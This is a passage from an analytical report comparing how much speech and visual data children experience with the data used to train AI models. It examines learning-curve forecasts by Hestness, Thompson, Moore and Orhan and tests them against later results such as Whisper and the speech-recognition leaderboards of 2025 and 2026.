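|---|---|---|
| Arriving at the retina, *The restless brain* | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| Both optic nerves, LeCun in 2024 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
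| Both optic nerves, scaled from guinea pigs | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Leaving the retina, *The restless brain* | 10⁶ | 7 × 10¹² |
| Reaching the input layer of the visual cortex, *The restless brain* | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

With either of the last two rates, a language model of 2024 had taken in more bytes than the child.

### Do bytes measure what can be learned?

Lex Fridman, who interviewed LeCun, objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may contain far more information than a byte of video. In Xie and Alanwar's example, the word "car" takes a few bytes and a photograph of a car takes a few hundred thousand. The photograph also shows the car's colour, shape and surroundings, but the extra bytes don't help someone who only wants to know what kind of object it is.

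The problem is easier to see with sound because engineers have compressed it so thoroughly. Xie and Alanwar cite a rate of 705,600 bits per second for speech at CD quality, 4,750 to 23,850 for intelligible speech over a telephone, and about 18 for text. An hour of speech therefore takes up 318 megabytes at CD quality, 2 to 11 megabytes over the telephone, and 8 kilobytes as text. A child could learn much the same words from the CD as from the telephone, although the CD delivers at least about 30 times as many bytes.

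In the written version, LeCun replies that video is indeed redundant and that self-supervised learning needs redundancy. This is fair, since a network can learn to predict the hidden part of a picture only if the visible part is related to it. But the argument supports only the claim that video has the right kind of structure, and gives no reason to count the bytes. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), LeCun and Manyika discuss how much of a video is unpredictable, and LeCun argues that a learner should discard such detail. By his own account, then, much of the 10¹⁵ bytes is useless for learning.

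A commenter in *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum discussion, pointed out that comparisons of sensory data should include blind and deafblind people, who become intelligent with far less data. Xie and Alanwar describe research finding that people born blind knew what animals look like about as well as sighted people did, except for colour. This undermines explanations of general intelligence based on the amount of visual data a person receives. It matters less for a forecast of machine vision, because people born blind have not learned to see.

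The same commenter wanted the models' visual training data counted as well. CLIP was trained on 400 million photographs, which at 224 by 224 pixels and three bytes per pixel total 6 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old's sight, sampled once a second at the same size, totals 9 × 10¹² bytes. By this count, CLIP's training set held about seven times as much visual data as the child had received, and the count is no more arbitrary than LeCun's.

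Hours are a safer unit for the anchor because a researcher can measure them and convert them into frames of whatever size and rate a model uses.

### Hours of speech

Estimates of how much children hear are usually given in words. Frank (2023) puts a soft upper bound of about a million words a month on what a child hears from the people around them, or 60 million by age five. At an assumed 150 words a minute, that is 6,700 hours of continuous talk by age five and 5,300 by age four. Xie and Alanwar cite a much wider range, 30 million to 400 million words by age 20. Spread evenly over the years and at the same speaking rate, that is 670 to 8,900 hours by age four.

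Recordings narrow this down somewhat. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) used cameras and microphones in the main rooms of 15 American homes with 17 infants, recording 12 to 14 hours a day for a median of 944 days. Software identified the minutes with speech and, in eight of the homes, the minutes when the infant was present. Those eight homes each had between 1,460 and 6,169 hours with both. The home with the lowest figure had less than half as many recorded hours as most of the others.

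These hours overstate the amount of talk, because the software worked minute by minute and appears to have counted a minute in full even if it contained only a few words. They also leave out anything the child heard away from home. Frank's rate gives about 3,400 hours of continuous talk over the same 944 days, so the two estimates agree about as well as we could expect.

The amount of speech near an infant varies a lot between homes. Raviv and colleagues recorded two homes for nearly the same time, 10,925 and 10,183 hours, and found 6,169 hours of speech near the infant in one and 2,631 in the other. Both children presumably learned to understand speech, so the larger amount is not necessary.

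Language models are trained on far more words than children hear. Frank notes that Chinchilla, for example, learned from 10¹² tokens, more than 10,000 times what a five-year-old has heard.

### Cameras on children's heads

For sight, the most direct measurements come from first-person video, recorded by a small camera on a child's head. The camera follows the head instead of the eyes, but *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking research in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the image's centre.

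SAYCam is the dataset researchers have used longest to train models. For *SAYCam*, Sullivan, Mei and colleagues recorded three children for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) lists 221, 141 and 137 hours for the three, about 500 in all, while *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) gives a total of about 400. At 11 waking hours a day, each child was awake for about 8,700 hours in that period, so by the 2020 figures the recordings cover between 1.6% and 2.5% of each child's waking time.

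BabyView is larger and sharper, with a taller field of view that captures more of what people are talking about. *The BabyView dataset* (2024) describes 868 hours of video from children aged 6 months to 3 years. According to *EgoBabyVLM*, the 2025.1 release has more than 800 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. That is about 26 hours per child, or 0.3% of their waking time over those two years. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) extracted 325 hours of speech from 19 English-speaking families in the 2025.1 and 2025.2 releases and transcribed it using software, with a word error rate of 35%.

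Other collections record more children for fewer hours each. *A year of nouns from English-learning infants' daily lives* (Kalenkovich, Koorathota and colleagues, 2025) uses monthly recordings of 44 infants from 6 to 17 months of age, with an hour of video and a day of audio each month. Such collections show how children differ, but a dozen hours of video per child reveal little about how one child's experience accumulates.

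Raviv and colleagues come much closer to covering a whole childhood. In the eight homes with fully processed recordings, their software detected the infant in 27% to 72% of the recorded hours. Their headline total of 1.18 million hours adds up the hours from every device in every room, including empty rooms. The recordings are better evidence about hearing than about sight, because the cameras are fixed in place and show the child from across the room, not what the child sees.

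SAYCam and BabyView together contain about 1,370 hours of video from 34 children, equal to 9% of the time one child has spent awake by age four. Estimating what a model would learn from a full childhood of video therefore requires extrapolating from these recordings.

### The child beside the training sets

The table compares these totals with image collections used to train vision models up to 2022. Video frames repeat the same content more than separate photographs do.

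| Learner or dataset | Amount seen or collected | Processed in training, with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age four, one per second | 58 million frames | |
| Child to age four, three per second | 173 million fixations | |
| Child to age four, five per second | 288 million frames | |
| Child to age four, LeCun's 2024 rate | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes | |
| Child aged five, Huber and colleagues | 10.6 to 85 million images | |
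| SAYCam, 500 hours of video | 1.8 million frames at one per second | |
| BabyView, 868 hours of video | 3.1 million frames at one per second | |
| ResNeXt, trained on ImageNet | 1.28 million unique images | 115 million images |
| BiT-M | 14 million unique images | 420 million images |
| CLIP | 400 million unique images | 12.8 billion images |
| SWSL | 940 million unique images | 978 million images |
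| SWAG | 3.6 billion unique images | 7.2 billion images |

At one frame per waking second, a four-year-old has seen 45 times as many images as ImageNet's training set contains, but only about a sixtieth as many as SWAG's. Matching SWAG would require counting 62 frames per second, far more than the eye's three or so fixations. By number of images, machines had therefore overtaken young children by 2022. They still have less first-person video, since the two main collections contain less than a tenth of what one child sees by age four.

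## How much data does a learning curve say is needed for a target error rate?

In 2019 Hestness and colleagues calculated that image classifiers would reach 5% error with about 100 million training photographs. A year later, a classifier trained on three times that many still had 13% error. An older forecast for speech was more accurate. In 2003 Roger Moore, a speech technologist, estimated that a recogniser would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recordings to make almost no mistakes. In 2022 a system trained on 680,000 hours came close to professional transcribers, although Moore had taken his figures as a sign that more data would not be enough.

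### Solving the curve for the data

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* measured learning curves by training a leading model design on random subsets of the training set, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, the researchers searched for the model size that did best, scoring every model on the same held-out examples. The experiments, which also covered translation, language modelling and speech, used about 50 years of processor time.

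For ImageNet, the subsets ran from 1 to 800 photographs per category. Below about 25 per category the networks did little better than guess, so the power law rests on the range from 25 to 800. For top-1 error, the fit is

error = 15.0 × m^−0.309

where m is the number of training images. With ImageNet's 1.3 million images the formula gives 19.4%, which was the best error for this type of network at the time. Setting the error to 5% and solving for m gives

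m = (15.0 ÷ 0.05)^(1/0.309) ≈ 104 million images

or 80 times the current data. Hestness and colleagues print 81 times and 103 million, so the difference is only rounding. The k^(1/b) rule for power laws, with k = 19.4 ÷ 5 and b = 0.309, also gives about 80.

Hestness and colleagues also projected the model size and compute required. The number of parameters grows as the 0.57 power of the amount of data, so the network would need 12 times as many, or 732 million. One pass through the images would take about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 84 days on a single chip similar to a V100. Spread over 100 chips, it would take less than a day. They thought the image and speech targets might not be far out of reach.

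The weakest part of the calculation is its long extrapolation. The fit covers a 32-fold range of data, and the answer is 130 times the largest amount in that range.

The 5% target is also doubtful. Hestness and colleagues cite the ImageNet competition paper for it, but the 5.1% human error in that paper is top-5 error, while the curve describes top-1 error. A machine had already achieved a top-5 error below 5% in February 2015. Top-5 error also falls faster as data grows, with a slope of 0.488, so cutting it by the same factor would take 16 times the data instead of 80.

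### Slopes and floors

Small changes to the slope, b, affect the amount of data needed a good deal, and an error floor affects it far more. Every row below uses a starting error of 19.4% at 1.3 million images and a target of 5%.

| Assumption | Multiple of current data | Images |
|---|---|---|
| b = 0.35 | 48 | 63 million |
| b = 0.309, as fitted | 80 | 104 million |
| b = 0.25 | 227 | 295 million |
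| b = 0.309, with a floor of 4% | 7,000 | 9 billion |
| b refitted to 0.363, with a floor of 4% | 1,900 | 2.4 billion |

If error cannot fall below 4%, a figure used here only as an illustration, then reducing it from 19.4% to 5% means cutting the reducible part from 15.4 points to 1. That is about a 15-fold cut, compared with about a 4-fold cut if there were no floor.

The fourth row overstates the effect, because anyone who added a floor to the formula would also refit the slope. The last row refits it so that the new curve matches the old one at 130,000 and 1.3 million images. Between those points the curves differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, which would be very hard to notice in an experiment, but the amounts of data they require for 5% error differ by a factor of 23. A floor above 5%, which the higher estimates of ImageNet's label errors would imply, would make the target unreachable.

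Changing the network's design has a smaller effect. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* found that better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. For instance, the curves for two quite different speech recognisers had the same slope. Under the ImageNet formula, a design that makes a quarter fewer errors at every data size needs 40% as much data to reach the same target.

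### The speech estimate does not match its own constants

For speech, Hestness and colleagues started from a character error rate of 9.5% with 425 million characters of transcribed speech, and set a target of 4%. Their slope is 0.291. The required multiple is therefore

(9.5 ÷ 4)^(1/0.291) = 2.375^3.44 ≈ 20

but their table has 33. Using the constant in front of the power law as well gives 19, and the slope of 0.299 from the original experiments gives 18. By their own formula, 33 times the data would bring the error down to 3.4%. The four other multiples in the table agree with their constants to within about 15%, so the speech figure is probably a slip, or a leftover from an earlier fit.

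In hours, the two figures are roughly 230,000 and 390,000. This conversion assumes that the 425 million characters come from the 11,940 hours of speech used for the original learning curve, which is likely because that works out to about 600 characters a minute, a normal talking speed.

### A power law for a whole field

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected published results from many research groups to find how much compute each improvement had taken. They defined performance as 1 divided by the error rate and found that compute for image classification had grown as the ninth power of performance. Halving the error therefore takes 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute.

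An updated version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, from 2022, draws on 1,527 papers and 785 models. Few papers reported how much compute they had used, and the researchers could work it out for only about 190 of the models. For 80 ImageNet classifiers they fitted

log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

and found β to be about 0.08, which means that compute grows as the 12.5th power of performance. Halving the error now takes more than 5,000 times as much compute, with a 95% interval from 1,500 to 17,500. Compute alone explained 71% of the variation in error. When they added the year of publication to the fit, three years of better algorithms turned out to be worth a tenfold increase in compute.

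In theory, improving performance could take much less compute. Prediction error falls at best with the square root of the amount of data, so doubling performance (halving the error) takes at least four times the data. If the network has to grow in proportion to its data, compute grows as the square of the data, and so at least as the fourth power of performance. Thompson and colleagues take the gap between this exponent of 4 and the observed 12.5 as a sign that much better methods may exist.

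The projected requirements come from two formulas that fitted past results about equally well. Compute grows as a power of performance in one and exponentially in the other.

| ImageNet top-1 error | Compute, power law (FLOP) | Cost, power law | Compute, exponential (FLOP) | Cost, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9%, best in 2022 | 10²³ | $1 million | 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| 5% | 10²⁶ | $1 billion | 10³⁰ | $100 trillion |
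| 1% | 10³³ | $10¹⁶ | 10⁹² | $10⁷⁵ |

Under the more optimistic formula, reaching 5% error would take 567 times the compute of 2022. That multiple is based on an exponent of 10.8, which was found by estimating compute from the hardware and training time. Using the exponent of 12.5, found by counting operations, would raise the multiple to about 1,550.

The 2020 version gave a different multiple for the same target. Thompson and colleagues print it as "105×" in a summary of their results, probably 10⁵ with the superscript lost. A ninth power gives 10⁵ only if the starting error is 18%, and the best classifiers of 2020 were already well below that, so the figure presumably came from another of their fits.

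Their projections have no dates because they did not expect anyone to meet the requirements. They thought the cost would be prohibitive and that researchers would have to find more efficient methods first. The largest AI training runs have recently grown 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a 567-fold increase would take five years, until 2027.

### Scaling up and scaling down

Hestness and colleagues and Thompson and colleagues both projected the compute needed to reach 5% top-1 error on ImageNet. The Hestness projection implies 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per pass through the data, so 90 passes, a typical number for training on ImageNet, would take 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is about 12,000 times less than the 10²⁶ FLOP that Thompson and colleagues projected. At their cost per FLOP, training would cost roughly $100,000 instead of $1 billion.

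In the formulas of Hestness and colleagues, the data needed grows as performance to the power of 3.24, and the compute for one pass through the data grows as the amount of data to the power of 1.57. Compute therefore grows as performance to the power of 5.1, so halving the error takes 34 times as much compute.

Thompson and colleagues attribute such gentle slopes to how researchers study scaling, which is usually by taking a good system and testing smaller versions of it. If the small versions are unusually bad, the curve looks steep and the system appears to benefit greatly from more compute. In the extreme case, a system that failed completely with one FLOP less would appear to scale extremely well. Their example is NASNet, a family of image classifiers whose compute grew only as performance to the power of 5.3. Extending that trend to the compute of one of the largest vision models predicts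 an error of 6.85%, more than 2 percentage points lower than any system had achieved.

The same objection applies to Hestness and colleagues, who fitted their curve to networks trained on fractions of ImageNet. But the slope of a curve fitted to a whole field's results mixes several causes, because groups that train larger models also change the design, the data and the amount of tuning. The results also come only from the minority of papers that reported compute.

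### What happened on ImageNet

By 2020, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had trained a vision transformer on 303 million images, nearly three times the requirement, before fine-tuning it for ImageNet. The curve of Hestness and colleagues predicts an error of 3.6% for that many images, but the model's error was 12.9%.

A shortage of compute can't explain this, because training used about 17 times as much compute as a single pass at the projected size. The method had changed from convolutional networks to transformers, but a better design should have made the result better than the forecast.

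Much of the difference comes from ImageNet's wrong and ambiguous labels, which can add 10 points or more to top-1 error. With multi-label scoring, the best classifier that Shankar and colleagues tested in 2020 had an error of 4.5%. So machines reached 5% error on this fairer test within about a year of the forecast, though with about ten times as many photographs as the curve required.

An error floor alone doesn't explain the results, though. If the slope had stayed at 0.309, the floor would have to be 11.4% to produce an error of 12.9% from 303 million images. But CoCa, the best classifier in Thompson and colleagues' 2022 data, reached an error of 9.0%, below that floor.

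The type of data probably accounts for much of the rest. The learning curve describes the effect of adding more photographs gathered and labelled in the same way. The extra hundreds of millions came from other collections with other labels, so the network learned less about ImageNet's categories from each one. The best classifier still had a multi-label error of 10.4% on ImageNetV2, so it had real mistakes left to fix.

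Label errors affect the forecast of Thompson and colleagues differently, by making progress appear to need more compute than it did. Suppose that bad labels account for 6 points of error. A classifier that improves from 18% to 9% has then cut its own mistakes from 12 points to 3, a fourfold reduction instead of a twofold one. The 12.5th power becomes a 6.25th power, much closer to the theoretical 4. The exponent rose from 9 to 12.5 between the two versions of the analysis, as one would expect if classifiers were approaching the limit set by the labels, although the newer version also has more models and better data.

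They were also too pessimistic about budgets. Training Grok-3 took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than the amount they considered prohibitive for reaching 5% error on ImageNet. Companies will evidently pay for that much compute, though for other purposes.

### Moore's hours of speech

Speech is a good second test because the forecast is older and the data needed is easier to count. Word error rate, the usual measure, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. In *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Moore (2003) noted that machines made about ten times as many errors as people, and asked how much more training speech would close the gap.

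Moore took his learning curves from experiments by Lamel and colleagues, who had trained a recogniser on broadcast news. With human transcripts, the word error rate was 20.7% after 33 hours of training speech, 19.1% after 67 and 18.0% after 123. Plotted against the logarithm of the hours, these results lie close to a straight line that falls by about 4.7 points for every tenfold increase. Moore extended the lines until the error was close to zero. He estimated that this would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours of speech based on one set of experiments, and 3 to 10 million hours based on another that used transcripts made by a recogniser.

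Moore estimated that a person hears about 10,000 hours of speech by age ten and 150,000 by age 80. A recogniser would therefore need between 4 and 70 lifetimes of listening. With 10,000 hours, it would still get 10% to 20% of words wrong, although a ten-year-old understands speech well. Moore concluded that researchers needed methods that learned more from each hour, which would make the line steeper. He had reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the work, *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001), where he put the requirement at up to 10 million hours, or 100 lifetimes.

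Moore's range greatly understates the uncertainty. Lamel and colleagues also reported errors of 53.1% after 12 minutes of training speech and 33.3% after one hour. A straight line through all five results reaches zero error at about 2,700 hours, while a line through the last three reaches it at about 750,000 hours. The longer training runs are the better guide, but they span less than a fourfold range of data, and Moore extrapolated from them by a factor of about 6,000.

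The choice of formula matters even more, as it did for images. People make mistakes too, so 2% is a more sensible target error rate than zero. The straight line through the last three results reaches 2% at about 290,000 hours, while a power law through the same results reaches it at about 10¹¹ hours, or nearly a million lifetimes.

These recognisers learned from text as well as speech. Each had a language model, a component trained on text that estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Lamel and colleagues trained one recogniser with over a billion words of text and another with only 1.8 million. After training on 135 hours of speech without human transcripts, the first had an error rate of 23.4% and the second 37.4%.

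### Whisper and the 680,000 hours

Nineteen years later, OpenAI trained a recogniser called Whisper on an amount of speech within Moore's lower range. For *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) collected 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, or about four and a half lifetimes of listening by Moore's count. About 438,000 hours were English speech with English transcripts, 117,000 covered 96 other languages, and 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations.

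To compare Whisper with people, Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings to five professional transcription services. Four used only human transcribers, and their overall error rate was a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. The fifth gave its transcribers computer assistance, and its error rate was 1.15 percentage points lower than Whisper's. The sample was small, but the recordings were varied and the transcribers were professionals doing their normal work.

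Moore's lower estimate therefore looks very accurate, though partly by luck. It was an estimate of the data needed to reach almost no errors on broadcast news with the methods of 2002. Whisper used a different method and still made many errors on harder recordings, such as 36.4% of words in meetings recorded with distant microphones.

Whisper may not have needed so much data, either. Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized version on fractions of the dataset and averaged its errors over 12 English tests:

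| Training data, hours | English word error rate |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

The last 12.5-fold increase in data lowered the error rate by one point. If each subset had the same mix of languages as the full dataset, the 54,486-hour subset included about 35,000 hours of English, roughly as much speech as Moore thought a person in their early twenties has heard.

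These results also provide a test of the forecasting method. Suppose a forecaster had seen only two of the smaller runs and had to predict the error with the full dataset. The actual error was 9.9%.

| Runs used, hours | Slope b | Power-law forecast | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 and 13,621 | 0.54 | 1.7% | below zero |
| 13,621 and 27,243 | 0.23 | 5.9% | 2.5% |
| 27,243 and 54,486 | 0.17 | 7.0% | 5.8% |

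Every forecast is too low, and the one fitted to the earliest measurements is by far the worst. The closest forecast, 8.7%, comes from a power law with a floor of 8.1%, fitted to the runs at 13,621, 27,243 and 54,486 hours. The slope that Hestness and colleagues used for speech, 0.291, matches this curve only over a short stretch around 14,000 hours. Their 4% target can't be checked directly because they measured character errors on their own test recordings. But their assumption of a constant slope up to 230,000 hours or more did not hold for Whisper in English.

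Other languages fitted the power law better. Their average error fell from 92.4% to 36.4% between 3,405 and 54,486 hours, a slope of 0.34, before the curve flattened. Radford and colleagues compared error across languages and found that it halved for every 16-fold increase in training data, a slope of 0.25.

### Why Whisper's curve flattened

Radford and colleagues suggest two explanations. English recognition may have been approaching human level, with little error left to remove, or the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to use all the data.

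Earlier experiments by Hestness's group offer some support for the second explanation. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours, which is 100 to 140 hours per million parameters. At the same ratio, Whisper's medium model, with 769 million parameters, would run out of capacity at roughly 77,000 to 110,000 hours, which is where its curve flattens. The networks' designs are very different, so this estimate is rough. The explanation also fits other languages better than English, because increasing Whisper's size kept improving its results on other languages but hardly improved them on English.

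The remaining possibility is that English error rates have a floor, because some speech is unclear and reference transcripts contain mistakes. Scoring can also inflate the error rate, because a plain word count treats harmless differences in spelling or formatting as errors. On several datasets, standardising the text before scoring cut Whisper's measured error by up to half. Wherever the remaining floor was in 2022, later systems have shown that some of Whisper's English errors were avoidable.

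### People and machines prepare differently for the test

Speech recognisers had matched people on a test before Whisper. In 2015 Baidu's Deep Speech 2 had a word error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech's clear recordings of people reading aloud, compared with 5.8% for human transcribers. Its developers suspected that general-purpose systems could improve little further on such speech. Radford and colleagues point out that by 2022 the best error rate on that test had fallen to 1.4%.

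Systems trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a person on other recordings, even when they matched or beat the person on LibriSpeech itself. Radford and colleagues argue that the two LibriSpeech scores measure different abilities. The systems were trained on hundreds of hours of very similar recordings, so their score measures how well they learned familiar material. The person had no training on that collection, so the human score measures how well someone copes with unfamiliar material.

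Whisper was not trained on the test collections, so its comparison with people is fairer. Radford and colleagues compared it with wav2vec 2.0, a recogniser fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. Both had a 2.7% error rate on LibriSpeech's clear recordings, but on 13 other sets wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. A learning curve measured on LibriSpeech alone would have shown no difference between them.

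A forecast has to specify the training data as well as the target score. Deep Speech 2 matched people on clearly read speech with about 12,000 hours of training audio. Whisper needed up to 57 times as much to match them on varied recordings.

### The recognisers of 2025 and 2026

Two public rankings now compare speech recognisers on common tests. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes one that covers 86 systems and 12 datasets and standardises how errors are counted. The other is AA-WER, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

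| System | Word error rate | Ranking and date |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large v3 | 4.2% | AA-WER, early 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT Transcribe | 3.3% | AA-WER, July 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 2.9% | AA-WER, early 2026 |
| ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 | 2.3% | AA-WER, early 2026 |
| StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR | 1.7% | AA-WER, September 2026 |
| Cohere's Transcribe | 5.4% | Open ASR Leaderboard, March 2026 |

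The early scores are from The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark*, which also reports that Google had not trained Gemini specifically for transcription. The July score is from The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs*, and the September score is from 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). StepFun's previous model had an error rate of 4.7%, so the new one makes nearly two-thirds fewer errors.

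Scores from the two rankings are not comparable. According to The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks*, Cohere's 5.4% beat Scribe v2 on the Open ASR Leaderboard, so Scribe v2's error there must be above 5.4%, more than twice its score on AA-WER. Choosing one set of recordings over the other would therefore change a forecast's starting point by a factor of two. With Hestness and colleagues' slope for speech, halving the error takes 11 times as much data.

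Modulate (2026), a company that sells speech software, says it trains on more than 500 million hours of noisy audio, 50 times Moore's highest estimate and over 3,000 lifetimes of listening. In July 2026 it announced that it ranked first of 88 systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard. The figures are the company's own, and an hour of audio without a reliable transcript is less useful for training than an hour of Whisper's training data. The extra hours may not explain the ranking, because the systems also differ in design.

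The rankings only compare machines with one another, so we have to use Whisper to compare the best recogniser with people indirectly. An earlier version of Whisper had an error rate within a fraction of a percentage point of human transcribers' on the 25 recordings. StepAudio 3 ASR, the best recogniser of September 2026, makes 60% fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 on AA-WER. If human transcribers would also do about as well as Whisper on the AA-WER recordings, StepAudio 3 ASR is more accurate than they are. But careful transcribers could easily do better than it on clear speech, since a professional who checks a recording twice might also get an error rate below 2%.

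## How much first-person video would a model need to recognise objects as people do?

In 2021 Emin Orhan, a researcher at New York University, estimated that models would need between a million and a billion years of everyday video to name objects in photographs as well as people do. In 2023 he lowered the estimate to 2.3 years. The later estimate assumes a larger model, sharper images and twice as many labelled examples. It comes from a formula that multiplies the benefits of more video, more parameters and more pixels, and nobody appears to have tested it.

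### Watching first, labels afterwards

*How much human-like visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need* (Orhan, 2021) plots a learning curve for ImageNet against hours of video, which can be compared directly with the visual experience of a childhood. Such curves usually count labelled photographs, which are not what children learn from. Orhan used 1,301 hours of video, or 54 days. About 500 hours came from SAYCam, recorded by cameras on three children's heads, and 640 came from films, which he included because watching films is a common pastime. The rest came from adults' head cameras and mostly showed cooking and the daily life of one graduate student. At five frames per second, the video yielded 23 million images.

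He trained networks on the video with two self-supervised methods:

- Temporal classification cuts the video into 16,279 episodes of just under five minutes and trains a network to tell which episode a frame comes from. To do this, the network has to pick up on things that stay the same while the camera moves.
- DINO gives two copies of a network differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same frame, and trains one copy to match the other's output. It treats every frame as a separate picture and ignores their order.

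Orhan then gave the models roughly the test that annotators A1 and A2 had taken. To match their 13 examples per category, he fine-tuned each model on 13,000 labelled photographs, about 1% of ImageNet's training set. He counted 90% top-5 accuracy as human level, which is between A2's 88.0% and A1's 94.9%.

To get a learning curve, he repeated the whole procedure with 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the video, taking each sample as one unbroken stretch. He ran the procedure three times at each size.

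### Seven points for every tenfold increase

These are the averages of the three runs:

| Video | Top-5 accuracy, temporal classification | Top-5 accuracy, DINO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 hours | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| 13 hours | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| 130 hours | 34.9% | 39.0% |
| 1,301 hours | 42.6% | 43.7% |

A straight line fitted to the temporal classification results rises 7.0 points for every tenfold increase in video. Getting from 42.6% to 90% would take 47.4 points, or about 6.8 tenfold increases. That comes to 1,301 × 10^6.8 ≈ 8 × 10⁹ hours of video, or about 0.9 million years.

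DINO was more accurate with every amount of video, yet the estimate of how much video it would need is about 1,500 times larger. Its advantage was greatest with the smallest samples, so its line is flatter, rising 4.6 points per tenfold increase in video. Doing well with little data therefore raises a method's estimate when a forecaster extrapolates this way.

Orhan also tested the models with 2% of the labels, and with a linear probe that used all of ImageNet's training labels. The table gives his estimates in years of video, with 95% intervals in brackets.

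| Labelled photographs | Temporal classification | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 0.9 million (0.2 to 6.7 million) | 1.4 billion (30 million to 300 billion) |
| 2% | 6,400 (900 to 90,900) | 2.3 million (0.1 to 200 million) |
| All, linear probe | 3.9 (1.5 to 13.6) | 1,000 (46.5 to 300,000) |

These are years of watching video 24 hours a day. A viewer who sleeps eight hours a day would need 1.5 times as many years to see the same amount.

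The intervals also assume that the trend is a straight line and that all four sample sizes follow it. Leaving out the 1.3-hour runs raises the estimate from 0.9 million years to about 16 million, well outside the original estimate's interval. Fitting a power law to all four sizes instead gives around 10¹⁶ years.

Labels affect the answer more than anything else in the table. With all 1,301 hours of video, doubling the labels raised temporal classification from 42.6% to 54.6%. At 7 points per tenfold increase in video, the same 12-point gain would take about 50 times as much video. For the same network trained on the same video, the estimate is either four years or nearly a million years, depending on how many labelled photographs the network gets at the end. The lower estimate comes from the linear probe, which Orhan did not consider relevant to the comparison because the annotators had learned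 from a few examples per category.

### Orhan's doubts about his own figures

On a poster about *How much human-like visual experience do current SSL algorithms need*, Orhan answered "No" to the question of whether current methods could match people from the same experience. He suggested that small changes to the methods might be enough, or that models might need a body and other senses. They might also need stronger inductive biases, which are assumptions built into a learner before it sees any data.

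Orhan thought the video was probably too varied, which would make his estimates too low. Almost half of it came from films, which differ in style and content far more than one person's days do. The rest came from several people with different cameras, and both training methods added variety by cropping and recolouring the frames. The models would probably have learned less from the same amount of video recorded by one person.

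He also expected the straight line to stop fitting near human accuracy, where each increase in data would bring a smaller gain. This too would raise the estimates. But a straight line might understate progress early in the curve, so he didn't know whether the estimates were too high or too low overall.

His other concern was the number of labels, which probably caused an error in the opposite direction. A1 and A2 had been hearing the names of common objects all their lives, while the models had only the 13,000 labelled photographs. He suggested using categories that people don't already know, such as obscure dog breeds. He also lacked the computing power to tune either method thoroughly.

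### Larger models and sharper images

The networks of 2021 had 25 million and 88 million parameters, and saw images of 224 by 224 pixels. In *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity*, Orhan (2023) pointed out that human vision is much larger in scale, estimating that the brain uses about 10¹⁴ synapses for vision and that the retina has about 6 million colour-sensitive cells. Perhaps the models needed so much video because they were too small to learn efficiently from it.

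This time he had 4,971 hours of video. Three-quarters came from Ego4D, a collection of head-camera recordings by 923 people, and films made up only 13%. But he sampled one frame per second instead of five, so he had fewer images than before, about 18 million.

Orhan trained vision transformers as masked autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. He hid 80% of each image's patches. The main network processes only the visible 20%, which makes large models practical to train. He used four model sizes, from 22 million to 633 million parameters, all at 224 by 224 pixels, and also trained the largest at 448 by 448 and 476 by 476. He trained each of these six versions on the full video and on three samples each of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of it, which makes 6 × 13 = 78 models.

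He then fitted one formula to all of them:

accuracy = (a₁ log n + b₁) × (a₂ log d + b₂) × (a₃ log r + b₃)

Here n is the amount of video, d the number of parameters and r the number of pixels per image. The table shows his largest model and two projections, with the 2021 results for comparison.

| | Years of video | Parameters | Image width, pixels | Accuracy, about 1% of labels | Accuracy, 2% of labels |
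|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, temporal classification (measured) | 0.15 | 88 million | 224 | 42.6% | 54.6% |
| 2021, DINO (measured) | 0.15 | 25 million | 224 | 43.7% | 55.7% |
| 2023, largest model (measured) | 0.6 | 633 million | 476 | 59.8% | 71.4% |
| All three doubled (projected) | 1.2 | 1.3 billion | 672 | 71.8% | 83.1% |
| All three quadrupled (projected) | 2.3 | 2.5 billion | 952 | 83.5% | 93.6% |

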